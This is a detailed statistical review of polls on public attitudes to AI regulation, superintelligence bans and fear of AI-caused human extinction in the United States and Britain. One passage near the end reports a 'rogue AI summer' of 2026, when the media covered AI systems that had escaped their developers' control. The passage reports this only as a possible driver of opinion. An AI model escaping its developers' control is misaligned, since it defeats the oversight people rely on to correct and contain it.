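The Searchlight Institute, a think tank that opened in 2025 and advises Democrats, gave respondents a wider range of policies to choose from. Most (62%) preferred continued progress with safety testing. The other 38% included those who preferred to ban further progress.

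Searchlight also asked people to choose between no further progress and no regulation, without the testing option. 30% chose no further progress, 34% chose no regulation and 36% were unsure. In a sample of 1,000, chance alone could produce a gap of about five points between two answers of this size, so the four-point lead for no regulation is best treated as a tie.

The second question did not offer testing, and 64% picked either the ban or no regulation. Only 38% had preferred anything other than testing in the first question, so at least 26% of the public must have wanted progress with testing but picked one of the extremes in the second. These people were choosing the extreme they disliked less. Anyone whose first preference was a ban would presumably have chosen it over no regulation, so the share who most wanted a ban was probably no higher than 30%.

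Some people who chose testing were open to some kind of ban. In FLI's survey, 34% wanted superhuman AI only once someone had confirmed that it was controllable and safe. A person with that view could reasonably choose "progress with safety testing", assuming that a system that failed its tests would go no further. A strict testing law can have much the same effect as a conditional ban, though it usually lets companies build the system first.

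Searchlight also has an interest in the results, because it encourages Democrats to take positions with broad appeal. A large majority for a moderate policy suits that aim, much as a large majority for prohibition suits FLI's. But Searchlight let respondents reject the moderate policy in favour of a ban, a choice that FLI and ControlAI did not offer in the same form.

### Why a middle option takes support from a ban

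In the AI Policy Institute's January 2025 poll, support for a ban was 48% when the alternative was no regulation and 20% when the alternative was safety mandates. Support also dropped in the institute's June 2026 poll when guardrails were offered as an option.

| Pollster | What the ban covered | Alternative | Ban | Alternative | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, January 2025 | Systems larger than today's, until research proves them safe | No regulation | 48% | 18% | 34% |
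| AI Policy Institute, January 2025 | The same | Safety mandates | 20% | 58% | 22% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Systems more powerful than today's, until research proves them safe | No regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same | Guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Searchlight Institute | All further progress | No regulation | 30% | 34% | 36% |

A simple model explains most of the fall. In it, policies lie on a scale of strictness from 0 (no regulation) to 1 (a ban), and people choose the option nearest to their own view. If the options are 0 and 1, everyone above 0.5 chooses the ban. If safety rules at 0.5 replace "no regulation", the dividing line moves to 0.75, halfway between the rules and the ban. A person at 0.6 would then choose the rules instead of the ban, without having changed their mind.

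In the June 2026 poll, 63% of likely voters were above the first line and 21% were above the second. The 42% in between wanted some regulation but not a ban. The model predicts that if the institute had offered all three policies at once, about 21% would have chosen the ban, 8% no regulation (the share who preferred it to guardrails), and most of the rest guardrails. Searchlight found roughly this pattern.

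Middle options also feel like a safe choice to people who have no opinion. When the guardrails option replaced the no-regulation option in June 2026, the unsure share fell by 6 points and the ban's share fell by 42, so guardrails drew far more people who had been willing to choose a ban than people who had been unsure. In January 2025, the unsure share fell by 12 points and the ban's share fell by 28. Unsure people probably played a larger part then, though still a smaller one than people who switched from the ban.

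Between the two polls, support for a ban rose by 15 points when the alternative was no regulation, well beyond the combined margin of error of about 5.5 points, but by only one point when the alternative was safety rules. Fewer people were unsure in 2026, and support for safety rules grew when they were an option. Part of the change may come from the sample, because in 2026 the institute interviewed likely voters and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. Either way, the results give no sign that more people had come to see a ban as the best policy.

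The middle answer is not always the most popular. A poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked Americans whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% said too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. But respondents could say "too fast" without supporting any particular remedy. People seem more willing to choose one end of a scale when they are criticising the current situation than when they are choosing a law.

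The 21% figure, which counts first preferences, is the better measure of support for a ban if legislators can pass workable safety rules. If attempts at regulation keep failing, the 63% figure is more relevant because it shows how many people would accept a ban instead of nothing. Campaigners who believe that no safety rule could control a superintelligence will say that the real choice is between a ban and nothing. The polls cannot settle whether they are right, since that depends on technology and politics rather than on voters' preferences.

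### Support in principle and action now

The research firm Public First surveyed Americans about AI policy in 2025. Its report, *What does the public think about AI?* (2025), which has the same title as the review by Dreksler and colleagues, found that people supported a wide range of policies in the abstract. They were less enthusiastic about adopting specific policies now, and more of them called those policies bad ideas. Trump voters were more likely to support slowing AI research, while Democrats wanted the government to provide stronger safety nets.

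One likely reason is that few people saw the matter as urgent. Just over 21% of Public First's respondents expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as humans at most mental work, before the end of the decade. By contrast, 49% of respondents in the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* thought expert-level AI would arrive within two years. The two surveys defined the AI they asked about differently, and FLI's respondents had just read about companies' plans to build advanced systems, which may have made such systems seem closer.

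Public First also found Americans divided over whether anyone could slow AI development, and over whether slowing it would be worthwhile if China then took the lead. The Fox News poll, which also mentioned China, found a large majority for caution. The results may differ because Fox's careful option did not say that the United States would fall behind, so voters could choose it and still hope to stay ahead.

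Mentioning a downside may have had a similar effect in a September 2025 poll for Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group that wants more oversight of technology companies. The group's *Ted Cruz and Big Tech Want to Move Fast and Break People* reports that 79% of voters wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release, while 57% wanted more government oversight even if AI progress slowed. Only the second question mentioned slower progress, but it also mentioned the government, which some voters distrust for reasons unrelated to AI, so the 22-point gap overstates the effect of mentioning slower progress.

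Other polls also show distrust of government. When Balara's Fox News poll asked who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. Nearly four in ten voters therefore did not want any public body in charge. Since about 80% favoured careful development, at least 18% must have wanted care without a government regulator. In Gallup's survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, while 48% wanted the government to test them and 37% the companies.

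Even so, surveys found broad demand for the government to do more. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026 and found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 53% of Republicans. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports bipartisan majorities for five specific proposals, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 86% support for independent safety standards. Public First's results suggest that people want somebody to supervise AI but agree less about which measures to adopt this year.

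### A ban on AI progress and a ban on superintelligence

Searchlight asked about a ban on all further progress, and the AI Policy Institute asked about a ban on more powerful systems. Either ban would stop ordinary improvements as well as superintelligence. Programs that read medical scans or help design drugs would stay as they are. People can therefore oppose these wider bans and still support a ban on superintelligence alone.

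It makes little sense to support a halt to all AI progress but oppose a ban on superintelligence, because building superintelligence would require further progress. Searchlight's 30% is therefore a minimum for the share who would choose a superintelligence ban over no regulation, and the true figure could be much higher. The wider ban would also take away the use of AI that the public likes best, medical research, while a superintelligence ban might not. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, although only 17% expected it to be good for the country as a whole over ten years.

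In practice the two bans are harder to separate, because developers improve general-purpose systems step by step and nobody can say in advance which step would produce a superintelligence. To be certain of preventing one, a government might have to restrict some less capable systems too. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar dealt with this by combining two measures in a bill they announced on 3 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a federal regulator has set safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

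Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal to ban superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported the following week that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans. This poll has the clearest result on a ban from a pollster outside the groups that campaigned for one in 2025, and the result is close to FLI's.

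The results agree partly because the methods were similar. Like ControlAI, Data for Progress asked about a proposal without offering a safeguards-only alternative, which could have drawn moderate voters away. It also asked about the permanent ban and the pause together, so voters who liked one but had doubts about the other could still say yes. The pause was due to end once safety rules were in place, which gave people who mainly wanted regulation a reason to support the package. The 68% is good evidence that most voters would accept a bill of this kind, but weaker evidence that they would choose it over a bill containing only the safety rules.

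The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements to keep anyone in the world from developing superintelligence. Voters are less united on working with other countries. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters from 15 to 18 May 2026, 51% favoured coordinating AI regulation with other countries and 49% favoured acting independently. About six in ten Democrats wanted coordination, while about six in ten Republicans preferred acting independently. A voter who supports a ban at home but rejects the treaties needed to make it work abroad would still count as a supporter in a poll that covers only the ban.

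FLI encouraged independent researchers to run more surveys on superintelligence, but few have done so. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, October 2026) reported that more than half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The figure came from Bryson Gillette, the firm FLI had hired a year earlier, so it is not a check by a new pollster.

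Large news organisations have mostly polled on AI as a whole. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they were hopeful about scientific advances. They therefore rejected a ban on all AI development, but someone who wants AI to produce better medicines, at a slower pace, could still support or oppose a ban on superintelligence.

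## Worry about extinction when the question names AI

A person can want AI slowed down or banned without believing that it could kill everyone, so pollsters have also asked about extinction directly. Many use prompted questions, which name AI as a threat and ask for a reaction. Since 2023, YouGov has used the same core wording to ask Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race". The share who were very or somewhat concerned started at 46%, fell to 36% by the end of 2024 and was back at 45% in spring 2026.

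### YouGov's series from 2023 to 2026

| Dates | Sample | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | – | – | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 adult citizens | 14% | 23% | 37% |
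| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 18% | 27% | 45% |

The first poll came shortly after the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development. YouGov repeated the question within days. It changed what came before the question and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible, but the result was almost the same.

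The evidence in the series is strongest for the fall that followed. YouGov (2023) still found 43% in November of that year, but a year later the figure was 36%, according to MarketingProfs, a trade publication for marketers. That is ten points lower than in the earlier poll of more than 20,000 people, a drop nearly five times the typical sampling error even if the later poll had a margin of ±4 points. The format also changed from a three-question poll to a longer survey about AI, which may account for part of the drop.

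The rise in 2025 is less certain. YouGov (2025) found 37% in March, with a margin of ±4 points, and YouGov (2025) reported 43% in June, with a margin of about the same size. To test the change, first turn each margin into a standard error, the typical size of a chance error, and then combine the two:

- 4 / 1.96 = 2.04 points, the standard error of each poll;
- √(2.04² + 2.04²) = 2.89 points, the standard error of the difference;
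- 6 / 2.89 = 2.08, the number of standard errors in the rise.

The rise narrowly passes the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. If opinion had not changed, two polls like these would differ by six points or more about 4% of the time. The true increase could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 12 points. Rounding also matters, because a difference of 5.6 points would have missed the threshold but could still have appeared as 37% and 43%.

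YouGov's respondents were more pessimistic in June than in March about several other things. The share who were very concerned about deepfakes, for instance, rose from 58% to 63%. These changes don't independently confirm that worry about extinction grew, because the same people answered all the questions in each survey. If YouGov happened to draw a few more pessimists in June, most of the answers would have moved together.

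The neighbouring waves are better evidence that worry grew. The share worried was 36% in December 2024 and 37% in March 2025, then 43% in June 2025 and 45% in April 2026. If the December poll also had a margin of about ±4, the average of the later two waves is 7.5 points, or 3.7 standard errors, above that of the earlier two. Grouping the waves after seeing the results slightly overstates the strength of the evidence, but the difference is large enough that worry about extinction very probably did rise between the start of 2025 and the spring of 2026.

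But the June 2025 figure only matched that of November 2023, and both were below the first result, from April 2023. The polls since 2023 show a dip and a recovery in worry, although those from December 2024 onward, taken alone, show a steady rise.

The main change since late 2023 is that fewer people are unconcerned about the danger, while the share who are very concerned has stayed at 18%. In November 2023, 47% were not very concerned or not at all concerned, and 43% were concerned. YouGov (2026) found 38% unconcerned and 45% concerned. Some previously unconcerned people seem to have become undecided, since the share answering "not sure" grew from 11% to 18%.

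The surrounding questions may have affected the 2026 result. In the published questionnaire, the extinction question follows one on whether military leaders or AI systems should make decisions about deadly force. In March 2025, it followed a question about people losing their jobs to AI. The thought of AI using deadly force is probably more frightening, but nobody has measured how much this affected the answers.

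The series also has no figures between June 2025 and the following spring, the period in which Yudkowsky and Soares's book and the Statement on Superintelligence came out. YouGov (2025), an AI survey run from 8 to 11 August, has no extinction question among its published results. The figure had already reached 43% before the book and the statement appeared, and the further rise of two points by April 2026 could easily be chance.

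### Who worries more

| Very or somewhat concerned | March 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 27% | 43% |
| Aged 30–44 | 42% | 43% |
| Aged 45–64 | 41% | 48% |
| Aged 65 and over | 35% | 44% |
| Democrats | 38% | 52% |
| Independents | 38% | 38% |
| Republicans | 35% | 48% |

Concern has changed most among young adults. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 60% of people under 30 were concerned, twice the share among people aged 65 and over. Two years later, people under 30 were the least worried group, at 27%, and by 2026 age made hardly any difference. The two later polls had between 200 and 380 people in each age group, so the margins of error are roughly ±7 to ±9 points. Those margins are too wide to rank the groups in 2026, but the fall from 60% to 27% is far larger than them.

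In April 2023, the people who used AI most were also the most worried about extinction from AI. Of those who used it somewhat or very often, 63% were concerned, against 37% of those who never used it. Both groups worried equally about nuclear weapons, so the frequent users were not simply more anxious about everything. The pattern was similar in December 2024, when 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, 13 points above the average. In FLI's survey in late 2025, however, daily users were among the groups most in favour of unrestricted development. The same people could hold both views, since an enthusiast may follow the arguments about extinction closely and still want AI to advance. The difference in worry between frequent users and non-users may not have lasted, because the frequent users of 2023 were early adopters, and by April 2026, 37% of adults were using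 AI at least weekly.

Democrats, Republicans and independents were similarly concerned about extinction from AI in March 2025. A year later, concern had risen by 14 points among Democrats and 13 among Republicans but had not changed among independents, who were also the most likely to be unsure. The four-point gap between Democrats and Republicans in 2026 is within the margin of error.

Concern that AI could end humanity has risen among liberals but not among conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026. The share of conservatives barely changed over the same period, from 45% to 44%.

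In April 2026, 45% of men and 46% of women were concerned, even though women were more likely to expect AI to harm society. Graduates were about as likely to be concerned as people without a degree, but less likely to be unsure. Among graduates, 43% were concerned and 48% were unconcerned. Among people without a degree, 46% were concerned, 32% were unconcerned and more than a fifth were not sure.

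### Predictions that most people call likely

YouGov began a survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo on 23 October 2025, the day after the launch of the Statement on Superintelligence. The survey asked how likely each of five predictions about AI was to come true at some point in the future (Yahoo/YouGov, 2025). The margin of error was ±3.1 points.

| Prediction | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Total likely |
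|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 42% | 64% |
| AI will become so advanced that humans can't control it | 25% | 38% | 63% |
| AI will continue to improve but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 39% | 61% |
| AI will become advanced enough to help cure cancer and stop climate change | 15% | 45% | 60% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 20% | 34% | 53% |

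The 53% is hard to interpret on its own, because a majority called each of the predictions likely, including some that are hard to reconcile. At least 24% of the sample must have thought it likely both that AI would never surpass human intelligence and that it would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. Fewer people called the destruction of humanity likely than any other prediction, by a margin of seven points.

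YouGov also asked the question in reverse, which gives an estimate of how much its direction affected the answers. In March 2025, 60% said that AI was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so, 24% thought this unlikely and 17% were not sure. By April 2026 the figures were 54%, 27% and 19%. These results suggest that about a quarter of the public in October expected AI never to surpass human intelligence. If everyone who was not sure had joined them, the total would have been between 41% and 46%. The October result was 61%, so at least 15 points of it came from people who would probably have called the opposite prediction likely too.

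Acquiescence is one probable cause. Another is that the statement combines two claims, so someone who was sure that AI would keep improving, but had no view on whether it would overtake people, might well have called the whole statement likely. "Somewhat likely" is also vague. To some people it means a better than even chance, and to others it means that something could well happen. People who use it in the second sense can apply it to two opposite outcomes without contradicting themselves.

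Answers to the preceding question in the survey support this looser reading. When asked whether AI would have a mostly positive or mostly negative effect on humanity, 47% of respondents said mostly negative. But 53% then said AI was likely to destroy humanity, so some of them had just said that the effects would be mixed or mostly positive, or that they did not know. Those respondents can hardly have meant that everyone would die.

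Respondents also had no way to say they were unsure, judging by the published answers, which add up to about 100% for each of the five predictions without such an option. YouGov's own series does offer that option, and 18% chose it in April 2026. Among the rest, 54% were concerned about extinction, almost exactly Yahoo's figure. The missing option could explain why the Yahoo poll found a majority and YouGov's series never has.

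The 20% who chose "very likely" are a better guide to how many Americans really expect AI to destroy humanity, though they will include some people who gave the same answer to every question. Yahoo and YouGov didn't specify a time frame, so the 20% also includes people who were thinking of the distant future.

### A technology, or a threat to survival

Between 18 February and 1 March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens how concerned they were that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. In total, 41% were concerned, compared with 45% for AI a month later. AI is a technology, so the first figure should logically be at least as high as the second. It should arguably be much higher, because nuclear weapons are also a technology, and 66% were concerned about them in April 2023.

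The four-point difference is within the combined margin of about ±4.8, so the two wordings may have the same effect. But the general wording clearly missed some people who would worry if reminded of nuclear war. YouGov found the same problem in 2023, when 43% were concerned about the human race ending from any cause, fewer than were concerned about AI in particular. People seem to react to the danger a question brings to mind, and "a technology" suggests nothing definite. The general wording did not lower the share who agreed when the same 2026 survey asked about intelligence. 65% said that some technology already was more intelligent than people or was likely to become so, more than the 54% who later said this of AI.

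People therefore do not divide a fixed amount of concern about extinction among its possible causes. Naming AI seems to add only a little to the general figure, perhaps because AI was the technology people in 2026 thought of first. Naming nuclear weapons added a great deal, at least in 2023.

Other pollsters, using different wordings, got higher figures in autumn 2026. On 16 September, Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Two days later, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) described a Politico poll, possibly the same one, in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. At the end of the month, the Quinnipiac University Poll reported that 73% were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival.

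Most of the gap between Quinnipiac's result and YouGov's 45% must come from the wording or the method, so these results don't show that fear soared over the summer. It is easier to accept that AI "could" end humanity than that it "will", and something can threaten human survival without ending it. YouGov's September figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. For YouGov's wording to have produced 73% overall, everybody else would have had to be far more worried than either group, which is hard to believe. Some real increase since April is still possible, because 61% of liberals is high for the series.

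### Concern, likelihood and support for action

Worrying about extinction is different from expecting it, though journalists often use the two terms interchangeably. Concern combines a judgement of how likely something is with a feeling about how bad it would be. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may be very concerned because everyone would die, while someone who thinks extinction is likely in the next million years may not worry about it.

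YouGov measured both in its second poll of April 2023, for nine possible causes of extinction.

| Possible cause | At least somewhat likely | At least somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 70% | 66% |
| World war | 67% | 66% |
| Act of God | 62% | 42% |
| AI | 44% | 46% |
| Inability to have children | 36% | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

The two measures differ most clearly for an act of God. Presumably many believers expect God to end the world one day and do not worry about it. For AI the totals were nearly equal, but this does not show that the same people gave both answers. On concern, AI also ranked below a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%), and above an asteroid (37%). A quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about aliens, which shows how readily people say they are concerned when a survey suggests a danger to them.

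Polls differ even more on how many people think extinction is likely than on how many worry about it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters for The Argument, an American magazine, between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Only 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, about half of Yahoo's 53%. Voters may differ from adults in general, but the wording probably mattered more. Some people may have taken Yahoo's phrase "destroy humanity" to include the ruin of society or of human relationships, while "extinct" has only one meaning here. Yahoo's question was also part of a list in which most people called every other prediction likely.

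Many people want action on AI for reasons other than extinction. In April 2026, 75% told YouGov that AI should be more regulated and 45% were concerned about extinction, so at least 30% of the public wanted more regulation without reporting that concern. In March 2025 the figures were 71% and 37%. Concern rose by eight points between the two surveys, while demand for regulation rose by only four, which could be chance. YouGov's first poll in 2023 showed the same pattern, with 69% in favour of a six-month pause on some AI development and 46% concerned about extinction. Campaigners for regulation or a pause can evidently find much of their support among people who are worried about something else or who simply think new technology needs rules.

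Believing in the danger also doesn't make it a priority. Just 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of the 27% who called extinction likely, more than nine in ten (25% of all the voters polled) left AI off their list. "Don't care" is a harsh description of them, because a list of two has little room for anything beyond prices, health care or immigration, and a voter may see no way to influence AI at an election. But people who expected AI to kill them and their children within a few years would surely put it in their top two, so most of the 27% must have meant something weaker or much further away.

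## Worry about extinction when respondents pick or name the threat

In June 2025, 43% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that AI would end the human race. In August, YouGov asked people to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction, and 16% chose "robots / artificial intelligence". The two results are compatible because respondents in June did not have to compare AI with other threats. Someone can be concerned about AI and still think three other causes are more likely to end humanity.

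### Choosing from a list in the United States

YouGov asked 1,128 adult citizens this question in August and another 1,101 in late September. The second survey was mostly about the Rapture, when some Christians believe God will take believers to heaven at the end of the world.

| Likely cause of extinction (up to three) | 14–16 August 2025 | 25–27 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% | 51% |
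| Climate change | 34% | 35% |
| A pandemic | 26% | 26% |
| A meteor or asteroid | 22% | 25% |
| Robots or AI | 16% | 12% |
| A volcano or tsunami | 15% | 15% |
| A religious apocalypse | 12% | 14% |
| The bees dying out | 11% | 7% |
| A solar flare | 7% | 9% |
| Zombies | 3% | 2% |
| Aliens | 2% | 2% |
| Other | 5% | 7% |
| Don't know | 10% | 14% |

In August 2025, AI ranked fifth among the causes of human extinction that Americans considered most likely. In YouGov's September survey, *The Rapture* (2025), it ranked seventh, behind a religious apocalypse. The share choosing AI fell from 16% to 12%, a drop of about 2.1 standard errors after allowing for the weights, just past the usual threshold for significance. But in the published September questionnaire, the question followed ten others about God, the Bible and the end of the world, which may have drawn attention away from AI. It seems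 safest to say that between 12% and 16% of Americans put AI among the most likely causes in late summer 2025. The September survey began nine days after the American release of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and it shows no sudden rise in that share.

The limit of three choices does not fully explain the low figure. The August percentages for named causes and "other" add up to 208%, so people who gave an answer picked about 2.3 causes on average. Roughly three in ten respondents, at least, must have picked only one or two. Even if everyone who chose AI was in that group, about 15% of the sample could have added AI to their choices and did not.

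The limit may matter more for comparisons between groups. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick AI (18% against 12%), but only 12% of Republicans picked climate change, compared with 56% of Democrats, so more Republicans were free to pick something else. The six-point gap on AI could also be due to chance. The age difference is more reliable, with 21% of adults under 30 choosing AI, compared with 11% of those aged 65 and over. When YouGov asked about AI alone in March, under-30s were the least concerned age group. Perhaps many of them thought extinction was unlikely but considered AI one of its more plausible causes.

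Few people choose AI when they can pick only one threat. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults in April of that year which threat was most likely to cause extinction, and 42% chose nuclear war while 4% chose AI. In the same month, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were concerned about extinction from AI. Opinion cannot have moved that far within weeks, so nearly all of the gap must come from the difference in questions.

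### The British series since 2016

Since 2016, YouGov has asked Britons to choose up to three possible causes of human extinction. This is one of the longest-running survey questions on AI and extinction.

| British wave | Robots or AI | Nuclear war | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5% | 38% | 31% |
| January 2022 | 7% | 43% | 42% |
| February 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine | 7% | 61% | 41% |
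| 2023 | 17% | 55% | 38% |
| January 2025 | – | 62% | – |

For six years, few people picked AI as an extinction threat. YouGov (2022) surveyed 1,747 adults in January 2022, and more than twice as many chose the bees dying out (16%) as chose AI. ChatGPT came out later that year, and in 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that compared the danger of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. YouGov (2023) found that AI's share had risen by ten points in 15 months, and that no other cause had gained.

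However, the share of Britons who thought a human extinction event was likely in their lifetime was much the same in 2023 as in January 2022, when it was 9%. People who picked AI from the list therefore didn't necessarily expect it to kill everyone. Some will have thought extinction far-fetched and picked the threats that seemed least unlikely.

Demand for precautions grew much faster. In 2016, 27% of Britons wanted the government to have realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI. According to YouGov, the share had reached 43% by January 2022, the largest increase for any threat on the list, and in 2023 it was 64%. Nearly four times as many people wanted a plan for AI as put it among the three most likely causes of extinction. Plans are easy to support, since 72% wanted one for the bees in 2022, although only 15% wanted one for an alien invasion.

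The same series shows how quickly news can change the answers. YouGov's *Nuclear fears rise among extinction worries* reports that the share choosing nuclear war rose 18 points between the January 2022 wave and the wave after Russia invaded Ukraine. The shares for other causes hardly changed, because respondents had not used all their choices and could add nuclear war without dropping another cause. An equally dramatic event involving AI could presumably raise AI's share just as fast.

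The latest wave, of 2,225 people, dates from 20 and 21 January 2025, according to *Likelihood of various human extinction events* (Field, 2025), an entry in a catalogue of British survey data. It predates the public launch of ControlAI's campaign, so it can serve only as a baseline. Most of the attention it received came from opponents of nuclear weapons, who had no reason to quote the figure for AI. *A wake-up call for the world* (2025), from the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), gives 62% for nuclear war and calls this a rise of 19 points since 2022. The rise is 19 points from the January 2022 wave, but only one point from the wave taken after the invasion of Ukraine. CND also says respondents consider nuclear war "the most likely cause", although each could name up to three causes.

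Britons, too, answer very differently when asked about AI directly. In December 2025, 75% told YouGov they were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity.

### Naming threats without a list

A list of threats reminds people of dangers they might not have thought of. Otto's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk, here meaning human extinction) describes a series of surveys that don't provide one. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that follows public awareness of the danger, asks Americans to list three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years", from most to least probable. It counts a person as aware if any answer refers to AI, including "robots" and "computers" but not "technology".

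| Wave | Named AI | Rise since previous wave | Rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | – | – |
| April 2023 | 12% | 5 points | 2.1 |
| April 2024 | 15% | 3 points | 1.1 |
| December 2025 | 24% | 9 points | 2.8 |
| 2026, after the summer | 34% | 10 points | 2.7 |

Otto's post is undated and presents the 24% only as that day's result. The sequel, the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, dates the wave to December 2025. The sequel is also undated, but it looks back on the summer of 2026.

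With 300 people in each wave, the calculation for the rise from 15% to 24% is:

- √(0.15 × 0.85 / 300 + 0.24 × 0.76 / 300) = 0.032, or 3.2 points, the standard error of the difference;
- 9 / 3.2 = 2.8, the number of standard errors in the rise.

If nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 200 comparisons, and one as large as the next rise almost as rarely. Together, the two rises are very strong evidence that more of these respondents were naming AI. They are weaker evidence about the American public, because the Observatory recruited participants on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The Observatory accepted only adults who lived in the United States and were fluent in English, and neither post mentions weighting.

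Otto calls the method "rough". Some participants did not take every question seriously, and some contradicted themselves. Otto therefore doesn't consider the 24% very meaningful by itself and puts more trust in the upward trend. Trusting the trend is reasonable if careless answers were about as common in each wave and Prolific attracted the same sort of people in 2026 as in 2022, but neither is certain over four years.

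The 20 months between the third and fourth waves include all the campaigns of 2025 and other developments in AI, so the series can't show whether the rise began before ControlAI's campaign or after the Statement on Superintelligence.

The Observatory suggests that the latest rise came from faster progress in AI capabilities and from the "rogue AI summer" of 2026, when the media heavily covered AI systems that had escaped their developers' control. The British reaction to the invasion of Ukraine makes this plausible, though the survey did not ask people where they had heard about the danger.

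The sequel's title also claims that "the curve is steepening", which is harder to establish than a rise. Assuming ten months separated the last two waves, the share would have grown by 4.5 points at the pace of the previous 20 months, but it grew by 10. The excess of 5.5 points is only about 1.2 standard errors, because chance errors in all three waves affect it. The Observatory itself calls this conclusion "somewhat more speculative" than the others.

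### Does naming AI measure awareness?

Commenters on LessWrong, an online forum, doubted that the Existential Risk Observatory's December 2025 result measured awareness. One objection was that the Observatory would count people as unaware if they knew the argument about AI but thought three other dangers were more likely. The other was that a place in the top three doesn't show how likely a person thinks extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million might write the same list as someone who puts it at one in two.

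Otto accepted both points but doubted that they made much difference. He thought most people find human extinction almost absurd, so hardly anyone has three other serious extinction worries that would keep AI off their list.

People fill in forms more readily than that reply implies. When Rethink Priorities put a similar question to Britons in 2024, about 90% of respondents gave three usable answers. They may not have worried much about any of them, but someone who lists nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic has no line left for AI. The share who have heard that AI might cause extinction is therefore probably higher than the share who name it. The Observatory's figure is better understood as the share who think of AI early.

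Otto replied to the second objection that the Observatory had also asked people for the probability of extinction. Many gave a number, sometimes a high one, even when they saw no existential risk from AI. The two measures usually showed similar trends, which supports the direction of the series, but Otto did not publish the probabilities alongside it. He said he was open to better methods.

Another reader thought that a group trying to raise awareness had nearly finished its work once a quarter of the public put AI in their top three. Otto was less satisfied, and concluded that a majority was still unlikely to support regulation aimed specifically at extinction rather than at problems such as job losses. His survey is weak evidence for that conclusion, because people can support a law against a danger they would not have named. He reported that even some of the "unaware" respondents supported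 a government-mandated pause.

### A list compared with blank lines

Rethink Priorities' British survey is the best check on the open format. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, also recruited on Prolific, but they surveyed 1,452 people and weighted the results by age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, they asked respondents to name three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked the categories by hand.

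An estimated 9% of British adults would name AI. Climate change was the most common single category at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%) and cosmic events such as asteroids (25%). Natural disasters, at 10%, were about level with AI. All kinds of war combined came to 75%.

A year earlier, 17% of Britons had picked AI from YouGov's list. Climate change, unlike AI, was chosen less often with a list (38%) than without one (58%). Elsey and Moss point out that most of their respondents gave three answers, while YouGov's seem to have picked about two, which should make every share lower in YouGov's poll. AI's share was still higher there. AI made up about 8% of all answers in YouGov's poll and 3% in Elsey and Moss's.

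Elsey and Moss offer two explanations, both of which they call speculative, for why more people pick AI from a list than name it in answer to an open question. People may not think of AI on their own but find it plausible once they see it listed. Or they may think of it but not mention it for fear of looking silly, and feel freer to choose it when a pollster lists it. The first explanation seems more likely to account for most of the gap, since people filling in an online form have little reason to be embarrassed.

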